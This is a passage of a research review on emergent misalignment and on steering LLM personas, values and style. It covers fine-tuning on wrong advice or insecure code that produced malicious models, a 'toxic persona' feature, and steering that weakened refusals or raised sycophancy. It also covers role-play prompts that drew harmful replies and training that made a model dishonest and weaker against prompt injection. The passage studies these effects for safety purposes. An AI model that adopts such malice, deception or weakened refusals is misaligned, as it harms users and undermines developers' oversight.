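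Training on wrong advice also changed the model's values, though it seems like an intervention on knowledge or beliefs. Unlike the documents about baking cakes at 450°F, each advice example shows the Assistant itself misleading a person who may act on what it says, so the model learns bad conduct as well as a false claim.

### Persona features

To find out what had changed inside the models, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This tool approximates each activation h as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary,

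h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant and nearly all the weights a are zero for any given text. Each direction d is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that give it the highest weight.

The dictionary had 2.1 million features. The researchers picked the 1,000 whose weights had risen most after training on wrong answers, steered GPT-4o with each of them, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it almost eliminated misaligned answers in the model trained on insecure code but only reduced them in the model trained on wrong legal advice.

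This fits the persona selection model, since wrong advice is more likely to come from a malicious character than from a helpful one.

Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including one for sarcastic advice and one for sarcasm in fiction. Steering with these features also made the model recommend harmful things, so some of the directions that control values in GPT-4o also seem to affect style. Values and factual accuracy were easier to separate. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with the satire feature could produce factual errors.

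The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Further training on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of it from the insecure-code model, and training on a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. After this training, though, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the habit that had caused the misalignment could partly survive after most of the misalignment was gone.

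### One bad character or several

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on any bad data selects the same malicious character, which should make the resulting models misbehave in similar ways. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, with 3,202 test items in all. They left out items on the same subject as the training data and tracked coherence, refusals and general capability. Models with nearly the same misalignment rate on the original eight questions often differed greatly in which behaviours had changed. Copies trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour.

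Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to the random seed. Two of their eight behaviours, hallucination and sycophancy, are closer to beliefs than to values as defined here, so a higher overall rate does not necessarily mean that a model's priorities have changed.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They took 822 ordinary prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activation for each prompt and calculated its cosine distance from the average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with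 −0.07 for models without the fine-tuning.

The true relationship is probably weaker than −0.73, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. For the three advice datasets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which gave the model more room to say something evil. Open-endedness was not a strong factor for insecure code, where the correlation still held.

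When Li and colleagues instead used a prompt to give a model an evil persona, distance made no difference. They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. Their results are evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but the persona selection model does not require one. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice could make a malicious character more likely in conversations that resemble requests for advice, but barely more likely in others.

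The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as Python functions that returned the same advice, and made similar changes to other datasets. Changing the format alone cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. In one model, the internal misalignment directions learned from bad medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those learned from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. A leakage matrix should therefore have separate rows for bad advice and bad code.

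The evidence that presenting insecure code as course material largely prevents the misalignment is also mixed. In the runs in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, models trained on the course version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.3% for models trained on the plain insecure code. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the course version may not be worse, but there is no sign in these runs that it reduced misalignment.

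### A malicious character that keeps its facts

Wrong advice combines false content with harmful conduct. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating assistant, with 6,000 answers for each character and subject. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on these answers, and trained other copies on ordinary wrong advice.

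Models trained on the evil character's answers expressed malicious intentions on unrelated subjects, while those trained on wrong advice hardly did. Training on wrong advice lowered MMLU scores across subjects, but training on the evil character's answers barely changed them.

One training example suggests why the evil models kept their knowledge. A user asks why their ankle hurts after cold showers. The evil assistant correctly mentions poor circulation, inflammation and nerve trouble, then gloats and tells the user to let the pain get worse. Training on such an answer makes the model more malicious but should have little effect on its medical knowledge.

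The safest conclusion from these results is that a model's values can change a great deal while its knowledge stays nearly the same. Training on an evil character changed values but not knowledge. This evidence is reasonably convincing, because a model that had simply been damaged would probably have done worse on MMLU. The evidence that knowledge can change without values, which would complete a double dissociation, is weaker. Training on wrong advice lowered MMLU scores without changing values, but in OpenAI's experiments wrong advice clearly changed GPT-4o's values. Su and colleagues' wrong-advice models may have been too small, or their training too weak, for the effect to appear. The lower MMLU scores may also reflect a learned habit of giving wrong answers rather than a loss of facts.

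The comparison is also weak evidence about how easily each kind of training spreads. The evil answers are openly malicious, so training on them has a larger direct effect on malice than training on wrong advice does. Su and colleagues did not match the two kinds of training for the size of this effect. Their evil assistant also speaks like a pantomime villain, so the training changed style along with values. An equally theatrical assistant that gives kind advice would have been a useful control.

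### Open Character Training

In Open Character Training, Maiya and colleagues trained three models to adopt 11 personas, including poetic, sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. The first stage of training used comparisons between replies. In the second, each model trained on its own writing in character, made up of 10,000 reflections on itself and 2,000 conversations with another copy of itself.

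The second stage made the personas more stable. In one test, the original model answered a user's first message, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". After both stages, the classifier that identified personas scored 0.86 to 0.95, depending on the model, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 after the first stage alone (1 would be perfect). Training also made the three models more alike. The average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona.

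Maiya and colleagues measured capability for only three of the 11 personas. The "flourishing" persona puts humanity's wellbeing first and tells hard truths, while the misaligned one hides malice in advice that seems helpful. The table shows, in percentage points, how each persona changed two benchmark scores.

| Model | Flourishing: TruthfulQA | Flourishing: MMLU | Misaligned: TruthfulQA | Misaligned: MMLU |
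|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.0 | −3.3 | −11.8 | −13.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −6.8 | +0.1 | −19.1 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.6 | −1.1 | −8.1 | −3.8 |

The misaligned persona lowered Llama's MMLU score by 13.5 points, whereas Su and colleagues' evil persona left it almost unchanged in the same model. The evil assistant gloats over accurate information, while the misaligned one is instructed to give plausible but misleading information, and its training data contained many subtly wrong answers. The effect of changed values on a knowledge score may therefore depend on whether the new values include deceiving people.

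The misaligned Llama may still have the facts. Researchers could check by training it briefly on harmless examples unrelated to MMLU, as OpenAI did to reverse emergent misalignment, and then testing it again. If the facts came back after so little training, it is very unlikely that they had been lost.

Some benchmark changes seem unrelated to character. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, rose from 59.5% to between 67% and 70% with all three personas (loving, candid and malicious). Such different characters are unlikely to all cause the same improvement, so something in the training procedure is the likelier cause. Maiya and colleagues had no neutral persona with which to test this.

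Besides capability, Maiya and colleagues measured coherence, realism, how well personas withstood attempts to break them, and which traits the models chose to express. The traits included both styles, such as "colloquial", and dispositions closer to values, such as "supportive". The experiments did not test whether the models kept their beliefs when challenged, or how they chose between conflicting aims when the style was held constant. The researchers describe character training as changing "manner over content", but their evidence for this is mainly a set of refusals in different voices. The model that produced the training replies also judged the trait choices, and the researchers acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce circularity.

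### Ten adapters for five traits

*Persona Cartography* (2026) adapts the same training method to the Big Five personality traits, training one adapter to strengthen each trait and another to weaken it. Each character's written description included an instruction not to vary on the other four traits. A larger model wrote both the preferred and the rejected replies, which gave a cleaner contrast than using the original model's ordinary replies as the rejected ones.

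They ran the full set of tests on Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller set on five other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each of the ten adapters changed its target trait more than any other, both in a questionnaire and in LLM judges' ratings of the models' writing. No trait was completely independent of the others. This may be partly because the model that wrote the training replies associates certain traits with each other, as people do.

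Giving an adapter a negative strength reversed its effect. On Gemma 3 27B, a reversed neuroticism adapter had a similar effect to the adapter trained to reduce neuroticism. Both made the model less frustrated in long conversations about problems with no solution.

Adding adapters together also worked fairly well. When the researchers combined an adapter that reduced conscientiousness with one that increased extraversion, each trait ended up close to where its adapter alone would have put it. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. In Llama, a combined strength of up to about 2 probably did little damage to MMLU scores, but higher strengths were more likely to lower them. Larger models tolerated stronger combinations.

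This is good evidence that traits can be adjusted separately to a useful degree, but the Big Five do not match the four components of a persona. The researchers' description of agreeableness includes trust and compliance, which suggest deferring to the user, and altruism, which is a value. Making Llama less agreeable made it more willing to carry out harmful requests. The adapter may also have made the model care less about other people, since lower compliance alone would be expected to make it refuse more.

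Making Llama more agreeable reduced its compliance with harmful requests designed to get past its safety training, but also made it refuse more harmless ones. Adding the adapter for greater conscientiousness still left harmful compliance lower than before, with little increase in unnecessary refusals. Conscientiousness alone had made harmful compliance slightly more common, so adding up the two separate effects would not have predicted the benefit of combining them.

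### The adapter that should have changed nothing

The researchers also trained a control adapter by the same method, with a description that told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. They then tested how often Llama apologised when a user wrongly said it had made a mistake. The control adapter raised the rate of false apologies almost as much as the adapter for greater agreeableness did.

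Most of the increase in giving way to users seems to come from the training procedure, though without the control it would have looked like a clear effect of agreeableness. The control also affected how frustrated Gemma became. An instruction to avoid extremes may itself create a recognisable character, perhaps a bland and accommodating one, or another part of the procedure may be responsible.

Training adapters in opposite directions gives another way to estimate the procedure's effect. Suppose the procedure changes a score by p, and a trait changes it by t when strengthened and by −t when weakened. The two adapters then change the score by p + t and p − t, so half the sum of these changes is p and half the difference is t. In an invented example, if one adapter raised false apologies by 20 points and its opposite raised them by 12, the procedure would account for a rise of 16 points and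 the trait for 4 points in either direction. This method assumes that strengthening and weakening a trait have equal and opposite effects, which a control adapter can help check.

In one part of the study, the researchers gave a questionnaire about 2,500 of Llama's conversations and searched the answers for underlying factors, rather than starting from human traits. They found four: tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (roughly, care about what one claims to know). They then trained one adapter to raise initiative and another to lower it, and both reduced epistemic caution. If caution and initiative were linked, the two adapters should have pushed caution in opposite directions, so a shared cause in the training is a simpler explanation.

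The researchers had difficulty removing the shared effect from the weights. Using a statistical analysis, they found a direction that separated the original model from all ten Big Five adapters, but shifting the adapters along it to correct for the effect also removed the intended traits.

### Value drift in ordinary post-training

Developers can also change a model's values without training it on a character at all. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) follows OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions, through each stage of post-training. The test has 43,960 questions, each of which brings two values into conflict, from a list of 265 values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "luxury". An LLM judge decides which value the model's answer favours. The researchers then gave every value i a score θᵢ, so that the probability of i winning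 against j is

1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

During supervised fine-tuning, values related to safety rose in the ranking, as the developers would have wanted. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better of two replies more probable relative to the worse one, then undid much of the gain, although the developers had curated the data. For example, the model was more inclined afterwards to go along with a user's psychotic beliefs. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, changed little.

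In another experiment, data meant to improve safety had this effect. The researchers trained the model on pairs in which the preferred reply was safer than the rejected one, and the model became less safe. The preferred replies were still less safe than the model's own, so learning from them could make it less safe. To predict a change in values, developers need to compare the training replies with the model's own replies as well as with each other.

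The test has a flaw that matters for any measure of values. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the highest-scoring answer is usually a refusal to help. A model that refuses more often will therefore appear to hold these values more strongly. The rankings of many leading models correlated with this tendency, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

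The researchers wrote a new test with questions that were unlikely to provoke refusals. Values related to safety still tended to move together, so refusals cannot explain the whole pattern. Llama models narrowly trained on financial, medical or sports advice also ended up with similar value rankings. This supports the idea that values change as a group, at least when the training data share a format.

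### Instilling values during pre-training

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to give a model its values before it learned to be an assistant. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the intended persona, and had a language model add first-person comments based on these principles to about 10% of the pre-training documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the training text. Half of the commented material was harmful and half was benign, so that the persona would not appear only in response to harmful text.

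Several models with 3 billion parameters were trained on 500 billion tokens. The comments appeared throughout pre-training for one model, only near the end for another, and not at all for a third. All then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations written to match the persona.

Early training had the larger effect on moral choices. In dilemmas that pitted one value against another, the model trained with the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other two favoured learning and creativity. The early-trained model also chose risky options 19 percentage points less often than the late-trained model and 18 points less often than the model trained without comments. In smaller models trained on less text, these differences were about 4 and 2 points.

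The late-trained model, however, was better at resisting attempts to make it comply with harmful requests. This resembles a double dissociation within values, between choosing well in a dilemma and refusing harmful requests. The two also separated in another experiment, where changing the marker that introduces the assistant's turn badly weakened the models' refusals but hardly affected their choices in dilemmas. A researcher who measures values only by refusals could therefore miss a change in priorities, or mistake a change in refusals for a change in priorities.

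The models mostly kept their capabilities, though the larger ones that saw the comments near the end scored slightly lower. Minder and colleagues could not tell whether chance or learning the persona caused this drop. They also found that early training improved the models' choices in risky dilemmas when the post-training replies matched the persona, but most of this advantage disappeared with ordinary replies.

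The paper goes too far in concluding that post-training cannot install values the model did not learn in pre-training. Its experiments showed that one kind of post-training failed to do so in small models, as measured by the probabilities the models assigned to multiple-choice options rather than by freely written answers. Only one model of each kind was trained at each size, so it is uncertain how large the differences are.

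### Whether style and beliefs stayed fixed

None of these studies changed a model's values while showing that its style and beliefs stayed the same. The evil assistant spoke in a theatrical voice, and Open Character Training aimed to change how models talk. *Persona Cartography* comes closer to a leakage matrix, but its columns are personality traits, and its control adapter changed how the model responded to false objections. The OLMo study measured values in detail but did not test style and belief alongside them.

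Minder and colleagues' design comes closest to holding style constant, because all their models learned to converse from the same replies. Differences in the style of those replies therefore cannot explain any different choices the models made in dilemmas. But models trained on the same replies can still write differently, and the researchers would have needed to compare the models' writing and test their beliefs under challenge.

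A direct experiment could use replies like the message to the father who took antibiotics for his flu. An editor would write two versions of each reply with the same warmth, length and format, one with the warning and one with something pleasant in its place. Researchers would train one copy of a model on each set of replies, then compare the copies' choices on new subjects, as well as their style and beliefs. Their choices should differ, while their style and beliefs should be similar enough to pass an equivalence test.

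The replies without warnings could still teach the model that antibiotics cure flu, so every training prompt should state that they do not.

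## Steering and ablation: do internal interventions isolate one component?

Fine-tuning teaches a model everything its training replies have in common, so the evil assistant learned a theatrical voice along with its malice. Steering and ablation can act on a single direction in the model's activations, so a researcher might hope to use them to change style without changing values. In the published experiments, they usually change the target trait most, but they also change other traits, by amounts that depend on the method, the model and the target.

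### A direction from contrasting prompts

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find a direction for any trait, given only its name and a short description. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to the Big Five personality traits. A language model writes 40 questions that tend to bring the trait out and five pairs of system prompts. In each pair, one prompt asks for the trait and the other suppresses it. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the other half are used to test the result. The trait's direction, v, is the difference between the average activations for the two groups of replies.

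Steering adds the same αv to every activation, while ablation removes the existing component along v, which may be large for one word and tiny for the next. Full ablation also has no α to vary, so a researcher who wants a dose-response curve has to remove different fractions of the component.

The subtraction keeps every difference between the two groups of replies. If a model asked to be warm also writes shorter replies and agrees more often, the steering vector is v = t + e, where t is the warmth and e is the brevity and agreement. Steering with strength α adds αt + αe, so increasing α increases both. Researchers can shrink e by matching the prompts better, but only for differences they have thought of.

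Anthropic tested its vectors on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, mainly for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Each vector brought out its own trait. The evil vector, for example, made a model talk about unethical acts. Anthropic then used the vectors to counter bad training data. One dataset contained only wrong answers to school maths problems, yet training on it made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination.

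Steering against a trait after such training reversed the change in personality but lowered the model's MMLU score. Anthropic had more success steering towards the unwanted trait during training and stopping afterwards, which kept the trait low after training with little or no loss on MMLU. While the vector supplies the trait, the training data put little pressure on the weights to change in that direction. The side effect on general ability therefore depended on when the researchers applied the vector, as well as on its direction.

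### Side effects in nine areas of behaviour

Siu and colleagues measured side effects on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, SteeringSafety, has 18 datasets in nine areas: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, factual integrity, and moral and political judgement. They tested 75 combinations of method, model and goal, using five methods to steer Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The goals were to reduce each kind of bias and hallucination, and to weaken refusal as a test of how robust the models' safety training was.

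Performance fell most on social behaviour, by 76% in the worst case. This area covers sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human-like qualities and needlessly prolonging conversations. Weakening refusal worsened judgements on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another, relative to the unsteered model.

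These are the most extreme of roughly a thousand measurements, so they exaggerate the usual side effect. On average, entanglement (the root mean square of the unintended changes) exceeded 10 points for social behaviour and for moral and political judgement in Llama, and was about 5 points in the other two models. For reasoning, it stayed below 2 points, partly because the researchers excluded the most disruptive settings. Models this small also tend to score not far above chance on GPQA, one of the reasoning tests, so their scores have little room to fall.

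The side effects of steering depend on both the model and the method. Steering models not to contradict a text they had been given pushed Gemma politically to the left and Llama to the right. Two methods each improved Llama's accuracy on a test of invented facts by roughly 50% over its baseline, but one made Llama contradict given texts less often and the other made it do so more often. A developer who compared the methods only on the test of invented facts would have missed this difference.

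The formula v = t + e helps explain this. The method and the contrasting prompts determine what e contains, and the model's later layers determine how e affects the replies. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest that each method picks up a different amount of irrelevant variation. A method that subtracts averages should work well when one clear boundary separates the two groups of prompts. A method that follows the largest variation among the activations may capture a more diffuse trait, but also more irrelevant variation.

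They also hypothesize that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so unrelated concepts have to share directions, and that the arrangement differs from model to model. Their experiments measured only behaviour, so the results cannot distinguish this hypothesis from the other explanations.

Siu and colleagues rank the methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. This ratio can mislead because effectiveness is a share of the remaining gap to a perfect score, while entanglement is in raw points. Suppose steering against bias raises a model's score on bias from 0.90 to 0.91 and moves every other score by 0.01. This closes 10% of the gap, so the ratio is 0.10/0.01, or 10, although the bias score moved no more than the others. The models started with high scores on bias, which may be why one method had ratios above 7 on bias even though no method closed as much as 20% of the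 gap.

A partial remedy is to steer only when a prompt resembles those the intervention is meant for. For refusal, this conditional steering was as effective as steering with no safeguard, and its side effects were close to those of the cautious version. It worked poorly for bias, because prompts about bias resembled ordinary ones, so the intervention switched on at the wrong times. When it was used to make Llama contradict a given text less often, Llama still became more openly biased, worse at moral judgement and less likely to refuse harmful requests. Conditional steering is also of little use to a developer who wants a warmer assistant, since the warmth has to be present in nearly every conversation.

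### Perpendicular directions and independent behaviour

The boldest argument for clean steering is Wang's claim that personality and reasoning occupy separate parts of a model's activation space. Wang used a penalty to push the trait directions towards right angles with one another, but this cannot support the claim because the penalty did not involve reasoning. It also applied only to the part of the network that predicts trait scores. Wang calculated the steering vector separately, by subtracting the average activation for neutral text from the average for a target character, so nothing forced that vector to be perpendicular to any other direction.

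Wang's main evidence of separation is a plot that compresses the activations for 1,000 text samples into two dimensions. Samples from characters with similar openness scores appear near each other, but this gives no evidence about where reasoning is represented. Wang also looked for steering strengths at which the model sounded villainous and remained coherent, but a coherent reply can still contain bad reasoning.

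Some of the Big Five directions that Feng and colleagues describe as approximately orthogonal are far from it. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal, or at right angles. It was 0.75 for "calm" and "dependable", an angle of about 41 degrees, and 0.64 for "outgoing" and "careless". *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) found even more overlap. In each of four models, three dimensions captured 93% to 96% of the variation among the five trait directions. Five orthogonal directions of equal length would give at most 75%.

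Feng and colleagues tested whether this overlap affects behaviour by steering Qwen 2.5 7B with the "nervous" vector alone and having an LLM judge score two traits from 0 to 100. The cosine between the "nervous" and "careless" vectors was 0.60.

| Strength of the "nervous" vector | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| +1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| +2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

At the highest strength, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. Feng and colleagues report this as a secondary effect of 18%, the rise in carelessness as a share of the rise in nervousness, and conclude that such effects stay below 20%. But at a strength of 1, nervousness rose by 32.6 points and carelessness by 7.7, which is 24%. Carelessness also started very low, so the 15.4-point rise took it to more than six times its starting level.

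The angle between the two vectors did not predict the size of this leakage well. The "careless" vector raised carelessness by 81 points at a strength of 1. If the vectors are equally long and effects are proportional to strength, then with a cosine of 0.60 the "nervous" vector should have raised carelessness by about 49 points, more than six times the actual increase.

Some pairs did behave almost independently. The "inventive" vector, which was nearly perpendicular to both "nervous" and "careless", changed the scores for those two traits by less than a point. In another test, the researchers held the "outgoing" vector at a fixed strength and varied the "compassionate" one. Agreeableness changed by about 5.3 points per unit of strength and extraversion by 0.6. This second result is less clear than it looks, because agreeableness was already above 90 and had little room to rise. The change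 in extraversion was 11% of the change in agreeableness, not very far below the 18% for a pair that Feng and colleagues chose because it overlapped.

A direction can be perpendicular to every other trait on a researcher's list and still affect something that is not on the list. At a steering strength of 1, the "inventive" vector raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen complied with from 25.3% to 29.8%. The "careless" vector raised it by 3.8 percentage points, while the "nervous" vector, which points partly the same way as "careless", lowered it by 4.2. These changes could be partly noise, but the angles between personality traits would not have predicted them.

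Making the directions perpendicular removes their overlap but also weakens the steering. Suppose the "nervous" and "careless" vectors, n and c, both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6. Removing the overlap gives n − 0.6c, which is perpendicular to c. Its component along n is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, so the same dose pushes the model 36% less far in the direction of nervousness.

The correction may also be far too large. Measured by behaviour instead of angles, the "nervous" vector at a strength of 1 has about a tenth of the "careless" vector's effect on carelessness (7.7 points against 81). Subtracting 0.1c might then be enough to cancel the leakage, and would lose about 6% of the push. This estimate is rough because responses to steering are often nonlinear, but one test gives it some support. When Feng and colleagues added the "inventive" and "nervous" vectors together, carelessness rose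 by 8.4 points, exactly the sum of the 0.7 and 7.7 points that the two vectors had produced separately. If leakage usually adds up like this, researchers can measure it and subtract it.

Directions that are nearly perpendicular can also be weak controls. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used regression to find the directions in its activations that best predicted the scores. These directions were nearly perpendicular, unlike those of Bhandari and colleagues. The two studies used different models and data, but they also calculated the directions differently. Regression can ignore activity that several traits share, while subtracting averages keeps it.

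Frising and Balcells found that directions taken from the last token of the prompt sorted adjectives correctly by trait but did not steer the model reliably. Directions averaged over the whole prompt worked better. When the model had to pick the five statements out of ten that suited it best, steering could move its choices from introverted to extraverted. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering made no difference at any strength they tried. In open-ended replies, it had little effect even without such a description. The directions are at right angles to each other, but this is not evidence that they control traits independently, because an intervention that barely changes the replies cannot affect other traits much either.

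The effect may have been weak because they steered only the last token of the prompt. Blas and colleagues steered throughout the reply and found that steering more of its tokens had a stronger effect. Their method changed the target trait most, but it also changed the others.

Blas and colleagues also checked whether the leakage followed the pattern found in people. In one well-known theory, agreeable people tend to be conscientious and emotionally stable, and extraverted people tend to be open to experience. The researchers counted a pair of traits as a match only if steering either trait, in either direction, moved the other as the theory predicts. About 46% of the pairs matched across 13 models, and no model matched on all of them. If the direction of each of these four effects were random, only about 6% would match, so the leakage is probably not arbitrary. It partly fits the persona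 selection model, which predicts that traits that occur together in people will move together in an assistant. But conscientiousness and emotional stability moved together as predicted in only one of the 13 models.

The evidence that personality steering spares general ability is mixed. Feng and colleagues report that a version of their method that sets its own steering strength left MMLU scores within a point of the originals. But the method chose strengths close to zero on MMLU questions, so the test mostly compared an unsteered model with itself. Bhandari and colleagues kept the steering on, and across ten interventions on Llama 3 8B, the MMLU score fell by 0.9 points on average and by 2.2 at most. On ARC-Challenge, a test of science reasoning, the average loss was 2.2 points, but making the model more extraverted or less open lowered the score by 6 points in each case.

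The paper concludes that steering preserves the model's reasoning and knowledge. The MMLU results mostly support this, but a 6-point drop on 500 questions is too large to dismiss confidently as noise, and it would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 2 or 3 points.

### One axis for identity, style and values

*The Assistant Axis* looked for a direction that represents the whole default character rather than a single trait such as nervousness. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and as the default Assistant. The axis is the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average for the roles. It lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most. In all three models, roles such as reviewer and analyst are at the Assistant end, and roles such as bard, ghost and trickster are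 at the other.

To find out what the axis controls, the researchers assigned the models jobs such as debugger or economist and asked questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, the models usually took the job but still described themselves as AI. When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen tended to invent a human life, Gemma tended to use non-human names, and Llama did both about equally. Qwen, for example, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

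With stronger steering, the style changed too. Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose. Qwen kept its role as a debugger but wrote of praying to "the god of the code".

A single process could produce this order if the identity test is more sensitive than the style test, as in a resource artefact, so the order does not show that identity and style are separate parts. The judge sorted replies into Assistant, human, non-human and mystical speakers, so it could detect a change in style only once the prose had become strange. A measure of warmth or formality might have shown a change at much lower doses.

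The axis also affects behaviour related to values. Prompts that asked a model to play a character who would help with something harmful succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful replies, usually by making the model give a harmless answer rather than refuse outright.

However, a persona's distance from the Assistant does not determine its values. In a test of Qwen, *The Assistant Axis* found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between how far a role moved the model from the Assistant end and how often the model answered a harmful question. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the default persona seems to make other values possible without determining which ones the model adopts.

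This bundle of traits appears to exist before post-training creates the Assistant. When the researchers added the axis to Gemma and Llama models that had only been pre-trained, the models more often completed "My job is to" with descriptions of therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often with religious or spiritual callings. They also mentioned friendliness and kindness more often when describing themselves. The persona selection model would predict this if post-training built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters in the pre-training text.

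The researchers also used the axis to keep models in character. They let a model run normally until its component along the axis falls below a threshold τ, and then raise it back to τ. With v as the axis scaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

If τ is 5 and the component is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and brings the component up to 5. If the component is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. This activation capping, applied to 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama, cut harmful replies to the role-play prompts by nearly 60%. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence stayed about the same.

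This is one of the better results for an internal intervention, because the researchers measured the target and four kinds of ability together. It is probably a little optimistic, since they tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and chose one that did well on these same tests. Capping may well also make the model worse at harmless fiction and role-play, which the ability tests would miss, because a request to write in a particular author's voice also moves a model away from the Assistant.

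### The Assistant's manner without its identity

A single axis cannot show whether the Assistant's manner and identity can be separated at a finer scale. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break the activations of Gemma 3 4B into features. They compared the default Assistant with four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) and with stories the model wrote. After filtering out features that were rare, present everywhere or tied to particular wording, they steered the model with each remaining feature and had an LLM judge describe what changed.

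Intervening on any of four early-layer features made a model playing a persona revert to the whole Assistant character. It would stop and explain how it would play the part, or comment on the task. Three of the four features had this effect even after the persona had answered a message, so they were not merely disrupting the instruction that set up the role.

Another group of features gave personas the Assistant's habits while they kept their own identities. One such feature made the personas repeatedly ask whether they could help. This is evidence that some of the Assistant's manner can be added without its identity, which the axis results could not show. It is harder to tell whether this is a change of style, because constantly offering help could be a verbal habit or could reflect a greater priority on being useful. Making the persona choose between helping and something else it wants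 would distinguish the two.

The study also found features for tone, which made the writing more formal, more childlike or grittier. They made up 5% of the features that survived the filters in the early layer and 21% in the middle layer. These features look promising for changing style alone, but the experiment was not designed to show that they do. The judge looked for the most coherent change each feature produced, and Danilov and colleagues named the features by their main effects. If a feature made the prose childlike and also made the model slightly more willing to agree with a falsehood, they would still label it a tone feature. The OpenAI researchers found such a combination in GPT-4o, where steering with sarcasm features also led to harmful recommendations.

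Danilov and colleagues report that the personas kept many of the features associated with the Assistant, while characters in stories lacked them. Both differed from the ordinary Assistant in having a group of features for what the researchers call immersive simulation mode, in which the model writes from a character's point of view. When a user expressed strong emotion, the default Assistant sometimes entered this mode too and became theatrical. Gemma did so immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. *The Assistant Axis* found a similar drift in conversations that resembled therapy.

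This complicates tests like those in the warmth study, where models made more errors after a user mentioned being sad. A sad message may itself move a model away from its usual persona. Comparing the warm model with the original on the same messages removes that effect only if both models move equally far. The warm model could easily move further, because it was trained to reply as a close friend.

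## Can a battery of tests detect leakage?

After releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic discovered that one component of the model's training, which covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, had contributed to dishonesty. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that the company left this component out of the next version. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests of the newer model, notes that it is somewhat less resistant to prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads) and gives the missing training as the likely cause.

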